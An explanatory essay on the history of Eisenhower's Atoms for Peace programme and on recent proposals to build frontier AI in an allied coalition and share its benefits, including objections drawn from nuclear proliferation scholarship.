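# Atoms for Peace as a Model for Building Advanced AI in an Allied Group and Sharing Its Benefits

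## What Atoms for Peace offered and what it kept back

Atoms for Peace was a United States programme of civilian nuclear cooperation with other countries. It takes its name from a speech that President Dwight D. Eisenhower gave to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. In the following years, the US government trained foreign scientists, helped their countries build small reactors, supplied uranium to fuel them and released a large body of previously secret technical work. Each country that took nuclear material promised in return not to use it for weapons. The United States kept building nuclear weapons in growing numbers and did not share the means of making them.

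The arrangement depended on separating peaceful from military uses of nuclear technology, and physics largely determines how firmly the two can be separated.

### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in weight but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235 (U-235) and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron strikes a U-235 atom, the atom usually splits, releasing energy and two or three neutrons that can split more atoms. A reactor holds this chain reaction steady. In a bomb, the reaction must grow rapidly before the device blows itself apart, which requires a concentrated lump of material that splits easily. Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* describes the standard American design of the early 1950s as a spherical core of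 plutonium or U-235 surrounded by natural uranium and high explosive. The explosive crushed the core evenly from all sides, which set off the chain reaction.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote and inspect civilian nuclear technology, assumes that one bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. Getting even these small amounts is the hard part of a weapons programme, and there are two ways to do it.

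One is enrichment, which means raising the share of U-235. U-235 and U-238 react alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their difference in mass, which is about one per cent. The United States did this in enormous gaseous-diffusion plants, which pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers again and again. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent U-235, and weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. Anything below 20 per cent counts as low-enriched and is of no practical use in a bomb. But reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than one might expect from those percentages. In natural uranium, each atom of U-235 comes with about 140 atoms of U-238. At 5 per cent it comes with 19, and at 20 per cent with 4. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed most of the U-238, and the same machines can go on to remove the rest.

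The other route is plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when U-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and decays over several days into plutonium-239. Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes some, whether or not its operator wants it. The used fuel is dangerously radioactive, so workers behind heavy shielding dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. Chemical separation is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements, and a reprocessing plant can be far smaller than an enrichment plant. A country can also avoid enrichment altogether by using a reactor filled with heavy water, which is made with the hydrogen isotope deuterium. Such a reactor runs on natural uranium.

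Civilian nuclear work overlaps with weapons work at several points. A reactor built for research or electricity also produces plutonium, though a small research reactor may take many years to make enough for a bomb. Highly enriched fuel can supply bomb material directly, and low-enriched fuel has already had part of the enrichment work done. People who run a civilian programme also learn reactor physics, the chemistry of radioactive materials and how to handle reactors and those materials safely, all of which a weapons programme needs. American industry saw the connection early. Hewlett and Holl recount that in November 1952, a week after his election, Eisenhower was asking about a proposal from the president of the Monsanto Chemical Company for private firms to build reactors that would produce both electricity for sale and plutonium for bombs.

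### From secrecy to the speech

Until 1954, American law allowed little of this to be shared. President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, on 1 August 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to own every American nuclear facility and all fissionable material, meaning material that can sustain a chain reaction. The Act also put nearly all knowledge of weapons, of fissionable material and of its use for power into a legal class, restricted data, which officials could not pass to other governments. That cut off even Britain and Canada, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Eisenhower came to think this was a mistake, and at a National Security Council meeting on 10 February 1955 he called American treatment of the British "foolish and stupid" (National Security Council, 1955).

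Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and American planners began to estimate how many it would need to destroy the United States as an industrial power. According to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), the National Security Council put the figure at 200 in 1950, enough to hit the hundred largest American cities if half the bombs reached their targets. The council expected the Soviet Union to have that many by mid-1954. A State Department panel under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer reported in January 1953 that 600 bombs might be enough, and that the Soviet Union could have them within a few years. The panel also wanted the government to be franker with the public about the arms race.

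Eisenhower liked that advice. His staff drew up Project Candor, a series of national radio and television talks by senior officials. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat* (1953) reproduces the outline of 22 July, whose premise was that Americans did not grasp how strong the Soviet Union was or how dangerous atomic war would be. George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, objected to giving people grim facts before the government could tell them what it planned to do. Eisenhower found the drafts dull and hopeless, and he did not want to scare the country to death. According to johnw's *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*, he complained that they had a Soviet attack followed by an American one, "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end". In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon about twenty times as powerful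 as its first, and that same month Eisenhower thought of an idea that gave the speech some hope to offer.

### The fuel pool

In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, start jointly contributing uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard the material, but its more important task would be to allocate it for peaceful work in medicine and agriculture, and above all for electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower conceded that the first contributions would be small, but argued that governments could begin at once, without first agreeing on a complete system of worldwide inspection, the point on which earlier negotiations had failed.

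Eisenhower's proposal also had a strategic purpose that he did not explain to the General Assembly. The United States had far more fissionable material than the Soviet Union and far more plants to make it. For example, if one side holds 1,000 units and the other 200, and each gives up 100, the richer side loses a tenth of its stock and the poorer side loses half. In NuclearPolicy101's reconstruction of the reasoning, steady contributions would keep Moscow below the number of bombs it needed for a knockout blow, while the United States stayed ahead. If the Soviet leaders refused, they would look bad to every poor country that wanted electricity. Eisenhower's staff called the proposal "Baruch by the backdoor", after the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the financier Bernard Baruch had presented and the Soviet Union had rejected.

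The scheme had two weaknesses, both pointed out within months. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, had found that the agency could protect the bank by diluting the material in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker to carry off one bomb's worth. But he warned Eisenhower that hydrogen bombs need much less fissionable material for a given explosive power, so limiting stocks would gain little time. Soviet officials raised the second weakness in private talks in March 1954, when they asked how the United States could expect to slow the spread of weapons by helping other countries run power reactors, which would make plutonium. Strauss's dilution method did not address this problem, because it protected only the material held in the bank.

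The State Department's policy planners, under Robert Bowie, took the point seriously enough to recommend that the new agency, which did not yet exist, run the enrichment and reprocessing plants itself so that developing countries would not need their own. NuclearPolicy101 also argues that the administration pressed on because it feared the growth of the Soviet arsenal much more than the arrival of new nuclear states. That explanation fits the design of the pool but fits the later programme less well, since by 1955 American policy included a commitment to keep material out of new weapons programmes. Neither superpower ever ran down its stockpile by contributing to the pool, and the United States made separate arrangements with individual countries instead.

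### The programme that followed

This required new legislation, which Eisenhower requested from Congress on 17 February 1954 and signed in August. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to build and operate reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the government. Section 123 of the act also opened a legal channel for exports. Before the United States could send a country fissionable material or a reactor, the two governments had to conclude an agreement for cooperation. The recipient had to guarantee that it would not use what it received for weapons or any other military purpose, or pass it on without permission. The president had to determine in writing that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security, and a congressional committee then had thirty days to examine it. Such agreements are still called 123 agreements.

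Governments signed up quickly. By June 1955 negotiators had initialled ten agreements, with Turkey, Lebanon, Israel, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, Denmark, Colombia, Brazil and Argentina. A month later, Eisenhower's *Remarks at the Research Reactor Building, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) gave a figure of 24 nations, and by February 1957 there were 43 agreements.

The *Special Report on the U.S. Interim Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954), a government plan of 16 December, describes the offer most plainly. Much of the offer was education. The AEC would open a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago in March 1955. The first course would last about seven months and take up to twenty foreign students, and the next would take up to fifty. Tuition was about $500. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, would teach four-week courses in the use of radioisotopes, the radioactive materials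 that doctors and biologists use as tracers and for treatment. The plan also included places for postdoctoral researchers in biology and medicine, a course in industrial safety and a two-month tour of cancer hospitals for foreign doctors. For poor countries with no one qualified to attend, the planners added a year or two of basic science at an American university. Strauss told the National Security Council in February 1955 that some 300 foreign students were on their way.

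The AEC also gave away libraries. Each contained about 10,000 AEC research reports, 28 bound volumes on nuclear energy and abstracts of about 50,000 other papers. In exchange, the recipient sent its own unclassified papers. American readers could already find the AEC's material in 42 public collections, but it was still a considerable release for a government that had made nuclear knowledge secret by default eight years earlier.

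Research reactors were the centrepiece of Atoms for Peace. They produce neutrons for experiments and radioisotopes for hospitals, and students can train on them. Planners in 1954 thought that no country could realistically move on to a power reactor until it had trained people on a small one. The American type used slightly enriched uranium, while the British type used natural uranium. Russell Kirk, who led an American atomic energy mission to Auckland, said in the New Zealand Press Association's *Reactor for Research* that enriched fuel made the reactor more compact and cheaper to run. It also made buyers dependent on the few governments that could supply it.

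These reactors cost from $100,000 to several million dollars. In December 1954 the planners expected each recipient to pay the full price, including fuel elements, assuming that foreign governments would be keen enough to do so. Within six months, Eisenhower (1955), in *Address at the Centennial Commencement of Pennsylvania State University*, offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor and to provide its nuclear material. The U.S. government capped its share at $350,000. In the same speech, he offered training and technical knowledge for power reactors to friendly countries that would invest their own money. He said he still hoped the Soviet Union would contribute to the pool, "but we cannot wait on Soviet decisions".

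The largest single event was the International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy, held in Geneva in August 1955. The United States had proposed it, contributed a large amount of unpublished technical information and built a working reactor on the grounds as an exhibit, at a cost of up to $400,000. Soviet scientists also presented their work. Two years later, American officials still considered the conference the programme's greatest concrete achievement. It also made more secret information public than anyone had planned. According to NuclearPolicy101, the French delegation went further than both superpowers and disclosed all it knew about extracting plutonium from used fuel, which put the chemistry of one of the two routes to a bomb in print.

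### Six aims

On 10 March 1955 the National Security Council (1955) adopted a policy paper for all this work, which it numbered NSC 5507/2. The State Department and AEC (1957) later measured their progress against its six objectives:

1. to maintain American leadership in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, particularly atomic power;
2. to promote such development in the free nations abroad as rapidly as possible;
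3. to promote cohesion within the free world;
4. to forestall successful Soviet exploitation of the peaceful atom;
5. to assure continued American access to source materials, chiefly uranium ore;
6. to prevent the diversion of fissionable material to non-peaceful uses.

Only the second mentions a benefit to the recipients, and the State Department and AEC gave two reasons for it: other nations would gain nuclear power, medicine and science, and the United States would gain political and psychological credit for providing them. Four of the others serve the United States directly. The sixth serves the recipients too, since they have as much reason as the United States to want to keep their neighbours from using reactors to make weapons.

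The minutes of the March meeting show that the council discussed winning credit for the United States frankly. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, remarked in a note to Eisenhower that much of what the paper proposed was for psychological and political advantage, and suggested putting a submarine's reactor into a merchant ship and sailing it round the world. Eisenhower liked the idea and called it "a travelling showcase", and the council asked for an urgent study. When it sent the finished paper out for implementation, it asked officials to make sure that actions abroad gave the United States the greatest psychological advantage. By then an interagency committee had worked out how to handle the press. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955) describes a plan to release news of peaceful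 projects just before and just after weapons tests, so that foreign newspapers would pay less attention to the tests.

The recipients could still have benefited, and the officials could still have sincerely wanted to help them. The Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget wanted a rule that the United States should sell or lease nuclear material and equipment, and give it away only in exceptionally compelling circumstances. Eisenhower objected and had the rule softened to allow gifts when they served American interests better. The rest of the paper similarly allowed generosity when it served the national interest.

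By February 1957 the State Department and AEC reported success on most of the six. They thought American leadership was secure, although Britain and the Soviet Union had announced larger plans for nuclear electricity. Soviet offers outside the communist bloc had mostly gone no further than isotopes and training. Uranium supplies looked likely to be ample until 1966. There was a notable exception on cohesion, because India, and to a lesser degree Japan, did not want to depend on the United States and seemed to be planning their own sources of nuclear material, free of outside control.

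In assessing the sixth aim, the officials noted that the safeguards clauses, which provided for accounting and inspection of supplied material, so far existed only in the texts of agreements. No American inspector had yet carried out an inspection under any of them, because the United States had not shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched material to any one country. India appeared determined to avoid safeguards altogether. The aim also covered only the diversion of material that the United States had provided. The officials now thought that new material a recipient produced with American fuel and equipment was at least as important. This was the plutonium problem that the Soviet negotiators had raised three years before.

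### What the United States never offered

The programme excluded weapons from the start. The December 1954 plan contains nothing about their design. Lay's *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Allied Countries*, written for the National Security Council in the same month as the UN speech, set out a separate policy for requests from military allies. The United States also did not offer to give up its own weapons. Eisenhower told the council in February 1955 that he would accept their abolition at once if anyone could show him a foolproof way to enforce it, but that he had become convinced there was none. During his presidency the American arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons to about 20,000.

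The United States also kept back the plants that make weapon material. A recipient could get enriched uranium but not an enrichment plant, and the research reactor package did not include a reprocessing plant. The amount of material offered was also modest at first. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954) mentions 100 kilograms that the United States had set aside for the planned agency. Eisenhower later promised the agency 5,000 kilograms of enriched uranium.

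Less obviously, the United States held back its best reactor technology and most of its money. A draft of the policy paper included a power reactor experiment that scientists from several countries would run together in the United States. Strauss opposed it because it would show foreigners very advanced designs and, he said, turn into a Tower of Babel. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about security and about offending whoever was left out. Eisenhower was not much impressed either and called the experiment a "gimmick".

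Power stations abroad caused a sharper argument. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, could not find any intention to build one in the draft. He told the council that the United States had held out this great benefit to humanity for over a year and would be in a very serious position if the offer proved "a dud and a bluff". Strauss answered that technically advanced countries such as Belgium would build power reactors with American advice and their own money. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's assistant for national security, thought the promise of cheap atomic power was "a cruel deception" for the other countries, because they could not yet use such plants. Eisenhower disagreed. He said a country would have years to train its operators while the plant was being built, and power that was too expensive in the United States might be economical in the Andes. Yet the offer he made at Pennsylvania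 State University that June was for countries that would invest their own funds. His UN speech had described electricity for power-starved areas as the agency's "special purpose", but in 1955 a poor country could get only training, books and half the price of a research reactor.

The planners of December 1954 did not commit to meeting every request, and the US government kept the final decision on who took part.

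People who write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, cite this history because they see a similar starting position. A few developers lead in a technology with large civilian benefits and serious dangers, and other countries want the benefits. The lead may not last, either. Eisenhower warned in 1953 that "the knowledge now possessed by several nations will eventually be shared by others". He responded by offering to share the civilian benefits, with conditions, while the United States still had something that others wanted. Some writers now propose that a group of allied countries do the same with the most powerful AI. Sceptics point to the plutonium in the used fuel and the people who trained at Argonne and then went home. The two sides disagree over whether help can be valuable enough for a country to accept conditions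 in return, without bringing that country much closer to the capability the supplier wants to keep to itself.

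## The proposal to build advanced AI in an allied group and share the benefits

Writers on AI used Eisenhower's framework before anyone drew up a plan for an allied group. Hatz's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* cites one example, P. S. Roberts's 2019 article *AI for Peace*. Two texts from 2024 turned the comparison into a strategy for the United States and its allies.

### Three commitments

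O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, starts from the December 1953 speech. He argues that the United States and its democratic allies lead in AI and should use that lead while they have it. He has three worries. Future frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) might help someone make a biological weapon or act in ways that people cannot stop. The first countries to get powerful AI might take most of the gains and make it harder for the rest to catch up. And each government will be tempted to loosen its rules to attract companies, even though every country would suffer from a catastrophe.

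His plan has one commitment for each worry. Member states would hold every frontier system on their territory to common safety standards, which would cover only catastrophic risks. The states that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that spread the gains, above all to members in the Global South. All members would work together to stop outsiders from building, buying or stealing high-risk systems, chiefly by controlling exports of AI chips.

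O'Keefe designed the commitments to support each other. The shared benefits compensate governments for the burden of adopting safety rules. A country outside the group could still undercut members by offering companies laxer rules, but export controls on chips prevent this, because training a frontier model requires a great many of them. If the group kept all the gains, the controls would be hard to defend and would attract few new members.

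The plan depends on chips. By O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the semiconductor supply chain's value. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

Private companies would keep developing the models, each under its own government's rules. A central organisation would set the standards and send inspectors, members would review one another, and the larger states would use their intelligence services. O'Keefe thinks an international body that regulates companies directly is not achievable for now. A state that broke the terms would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to chips and frontier models. Most states could join if they accepted all the terms, though he leaves open whether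 that includes autocracies.

### The carrot and the stick

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October 2024. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies such a coalition would probably rely on. He proposes an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which he calls the stick. The carrot would be an offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. He adds in brackets that "this would be a bit analogous to 'Atoms for Peace'".

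As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Amodei hopes they would eventually be better off taking the same bargain, in which they stop competing with the democracies in return for receiving the benefits and not having to fight a stronger enemy.

O'Keefe asks recipients for safety rules and help with export controls, which an autocracy could provide. Amodei asks them for political support, and he also expects the coalition to offer information and AI services that autocratic governments cannot block. A dictator who accepted Amodei's terms would therefore be supporting a strategy that ultimately aims to remove him from power.

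In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, returned to the subject and kept the coalition. He still wants the United States and its democratic allies to achieve predominance in powerful AI, so that they can defend themselves against autocracies and contain them. He lists five defences against the use of AI to seize power:

- refusing to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party;
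- giving democracies AI for their defence;
- limiting what democratic governments may do with it at home;
- creating an international taboo against the worst abuses;
- watching AI companies closely.

An offer to share benefits with other countries is not among them. Amodei also considers large data centres in undemocratic countries a danger, though a lesser one, because a government could seize them and use the AI running there. This is a problem for any plan to share computing power by building data centres abroad.

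### A joint project under American control

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further by proposing that the allies build the models together. He proposes four institutions, which governments could set up over years or decades.

Each country would first regulate any training run (the computation that produces a model) that uses more than about 10^26 arithmetic operations. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would then harmonise the national rules, check compliance and promote access to AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would be based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that failed to meet the agency's standards. Finally, the US government,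 its allies and the leading Western companies would pool their resources in one project to train frontier models.

Cost is a large part of the case for pooling. Belfield expected that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. The data centre would draw 5 gigawatts and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The allies also have things the United States needs, including the chip industry, skilled people in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. They could threaten to use these for their own project, although he doubts that countries that depend on American protection would carry out the threat.

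Belfield's closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads that programme, and allies rank in tiers based partly on what they pay. The United States would most likely make the final decisions in the AI project too, though it would consult its partners, and they could leave if they were unhappy. Belfield ranks this arrangement against a project run by companies and one run by a single country. He puts it first on five of seven criteria: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to a debate.

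The project could give member countries access in two ways. It could keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and let users reach the model over the internet. Or it could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and sell access there. Belfield compares the second arrangement to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would have to watch the licence holders, who might copy the model or retrain it to do something dangerous. The project could also pass on its older chips when it bought new ones.

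A country that failed to meet the standards would get no more advanced chips until it complied. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date quickly, so a government cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. He accepts that the plan would be much less useful if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge concentrations of chips unnecessary.

His proposal offers much less to countries outside the project. In a footnote, he gives the moral case for sharing benefits with the Global South, but adds that many international agreements are exchanges. Poorer countries might be able to offer their data in return, or help prevent misuse that would harm everyone. He leaves the terms of such a deal to further research.

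### Shares, votes and good standing

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the most exact terms and includes a draft treaty. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the international body founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The design has two main aims. The first is to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, so that it can slow down or pause at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. The second is to make it harder for the leading country to turn into a dictatorship.

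The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip industry. Taiwan is even more important to it, but Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. One or more companies would build the models under contract.

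The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and each would invest in proportion. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. Most of these countries would receive small holdings. If 150 qualified, the equal half would give each about 0.03 per cent of the project. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

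Countries' votes would be proportional to their equity, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could settle ordinary questions alone. Major questions, such as when to deploy a model or whether a country is in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty does not. Shares owned by companies carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Under the draft treaty, it could then make every major decision by itself.

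Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project unless the project approved. They would also accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. In return, they would get a share of the profits proportional to their investment, some influence over decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips.

A country could also benefit without joining. To be in good standing, a non-member would have to show that it had not attempted such a training run without permission, and it must not have attacked members, by computer or otherwise. It would then receive:

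- a fraction of the profits;
- paid access to the models that the project chose to open up;
- the right to trade in products developed by AI;
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty;
- a fair share of any resources that AI made newly valuable.

A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this, and members would exclude it from AI-related trade. Forethought thinks sharing benefits with outsiders is fair, and also practical, because a government that gains from the project has less to gain from stealing its models or cutting corners on safety to catch up.

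Forethought also plans for the possibility that the United States breaks the terms. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. In footnotes to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author concedes that Washington might not accept the switches, and says they have become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

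In another version of the proposal, middle-sized economies take the lead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls them "bridge powers". The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University argues that such countries could pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models together. Otherwise, it argues, they must depend on somebody else's AI or limit their use of AI and fall behind.

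### What the group would share

Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the ways to share AI's benefits into sharing resources, access and profits. The proposals include all three, along with some political benefits. These benefits differ a good deal in how much a supplier could take back after a breach.

| What the recipient gets | Where it appears | What the supplier could take back |
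|---|---|---|
| Use of a model that runs on the supplier's computers | O'Keefe, Belfield, Forethought | All future use |
| Model weights, held by a licensed body | Belfield | Very little once someone has made a copy |
| Computing power for running models | O'Keefe | All of it, if the computers are in the supplier's country |
| Advanced chips | Belfield; Forethought, for members | New chips, but not easily those already delivered |
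| Equity or a share of profits | Forethought | Future payments |
| Cash | O'Keefe | Future payments |
| Training and help in adapting models to local needs | O'Keefe | Future help, but not what people have learned |
| A vote or a say in decisions | Belfield, Forethought | The vote or the consultation |

A supplier that cares most about control would choose remote access and annual payments, while a recipient that fears being cut off would rather have chips, weights and trained people. O'Keefe thinks recipient countries should take the lead in saying what they want. But he also wants the benefits to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", and he does not claim to know how to achieve both.

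The American government already offers some of the items in the table. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described an American AI Export Program. According to the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, it includes new financing for buyers, a technology corps within the Peace Corps, and a scheme to combine partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. The United States also leads a coalition on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, although the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* warns that the coalition could damage faith in American leadership if its main projects are not built. The most valuable item is access to the world's most powerful models, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was blocking allies from them.

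### The argument as premises

None of these writers sets out the case as a chain of premises, and they do not agree on every step. Put together, the strongest version needs seven:

1. A group of allies can get well ahead in frontier AI and stay ahead for long enough to set terms, because it controls the supply of advanced chips.
2. It is better for this group to lead than for private companies, a single country or an authoritarian rival.
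3. The group can offer benefits that other governments want enough to accept limits on their own AI.
4. These benefits do not bring a recipient much closer to building dangerous AI itself.
5. A country that has the benefits will feel less need for a frontier programme of its own.
6. The group can detect a breach and withdraw the benefits, and the country cannot get them from someone else.
7. The group will deliver what it promised, and go on delivering after it has what it wanted.

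If all seven are true, the case for the proposal is strong. Most countries have no realistic chance of building frontier AI alone, so they would give up little and gain a lot by joining. The leading countries would face less theft and less pressure to race, and could use the extra time to work on safety. If they refused to share, other governments would have strong reason to evade the controls.

But benefits generous enough to change a government's plans are likely to include the skills, chips or models that would help it most if it later broke away. The third and fourth premises are therefore hard to satisfy together. A government could also accept the limits to get the benefits and still want its own programme, so the fifth premise needs separate evidence.

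The last premise concerns the suppliers, who would no longer need anyone's cooperation if their coalition gained an overwhelming lead in AI. Other governments know this when they decide whether to sign. Forethought proposes equity and shut-off switches to try to reassure them. O'Keefe notes that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's benefit-sharing has fallen short of its aspirations.

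### What comes from 1953

Much of this argument came after Eisenhower's speech. His fuel pool needed the Soviet Union as a contributor, but most of the AI plans exclude the main rival, at least at first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is closer to Eisenhower on this point. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he has proposed an international AI forum, arguing that rival powers have managed to govern dangerous technologies together, and that, like Eisenhower, he wants to spread the benefits. The other idea clearly inherited from Eisenhower is Belfield's central supplier, which Belfield himself compares to the fuel pool.

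The agreements for cooperation that followed the speech barred recipients only from using American supplies for weapons. A recipient could comply and still start a weapons programme with its own uranium in a separate facility.

The larger exchange, in which a country gives up the dangerous capability altogether in return for access to the peaceful one, comes from the NPT. Members without nuclear weapons renounce them, accept inspection of all their nuclear material and keep a right to civilian technology. Belfield takes his rule on chips from Article III, which puts limits on nuclear exports to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Hatz describes Atoms for Peace as a "grand bargain" in which countries accepted limits on weapons development, but that description fits the 1968 NPT better than the 1955 agreements.

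The nuclear powers also promised in the NPT to negotiate towards disarmament. None of the AI plans includes a commitment by the leading group to work towards giving up its lead, although Forethought would replace its treaty with a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The plans for pressuring outsiders have a different precedent in COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. O'Keefe expects his group to look like COCOM at first. Belfield and Forethought took their precedents for building the technology together from fighter aircraft and satellites. Atoms for Peace could not provide one, since Eisenhower dismissed even a shared experimental power reactor as a gimmick.

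## Four objections to the model

The model rests on seven premises, and critics have attacked different ones. Scholars of nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, doubt that a supplier can share a technology for civilian use without also giving away much of what is needed for military use. Writers who take the recipients' side object to the terms of sharing. Other critics think AI is too different from nuclear technology for the precedent to be of much use. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants the whole world to benefit from AI but thinks the race to build the most powerful systems could end in catastrophe for everyone, including the winner.

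### Sharing spreads the capability

This worry is older than Atoms for Peace. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American government study behind the Baruch plan, described peaceful and military atomic development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". It concluded that governments could not trust any country to develop atomic power, because even a mainly peaceful programme might yield material for bombs. Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter revived the point in the 1960s. They thought the usual separation of civilian from military atoms was "a distinction without much difference". The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Security Studies*, calls their critique the first harsh criticism of Atoms for Peace's effect on proliferation.

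Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that countries that receive peaceful nuclear help are more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also face a security threat. He uses data on more than 2,000 cooperation agreements. His argument covers help that is not obviously sensitive, such as training scientists and supplying research reactors, which was most of what Eisenhower had to offer in 1955. He advises suppliers to reconsider their willingness to help.

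If he is right, a government can be sincere when it promises to keep its reactors peaceful. But the help gives it trained people, working facilities and officials who want to expand them, so a bomb would cost it much less than before. If a neighbour tests a weapon some years later, the government may reconsider building one. Safeguards do not deal with this well, because inspectors can account for fuel but cannot take back what people have learned.

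Leonard Weiss makes a slightly different charge, that the programme accelerated proliferation. In *Atoms for Peace* (2003), he wrote that this had been settled for some time. By this test, a country that would have built a bomb anyway still counts against the programme if American help let it build one sooner or gave it a more advanced arsenal. Potter, in *Atoms for Peace Program*, agrees that the programme accelerated proliferation. He thinks the dilemma remains, since civilian and military uses need essentially the same raw materials and technology.

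The same reasoning would apply to a coalition that helped other countries build data centres and trained their engineers to adapt frontier models. Most of those engineers would work on systems for hospitals and tax offices, but their government would also call on them if it later wanted to build its own frontier model.

The fullest defence of Eisenhower's programme concedes most of this. Peter Lavoy, in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, calls Weiss's verdict "correct but somewhat incomplete". He credits the programme with the IAEA, the concept of safeguards and the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, and says that these later helped to detect and defeat military diversions in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. Argentina and Brazil are weaker examples because, as Lavoy also writes, they had no nuclear research programmes before American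 promotion stimulated their interest. The safeguards there were partly containing a problem that the United States had helped to create.

A better reply is that secrecy would not have stopped more countries from acquiring nuclear knowledge, according to *Sombra y Sustancia*, a 2003 article in the IAEA Bulletin. Atoms for Peace sped up the spread but also brought a set of rules. Lavoy adds that the Soviet Union would soon have been able to offer peaceful nuclear help of its own. If both are right, critics who compare the programme with a world in which nobody shared anything are using an alternative that was not available to the United States.

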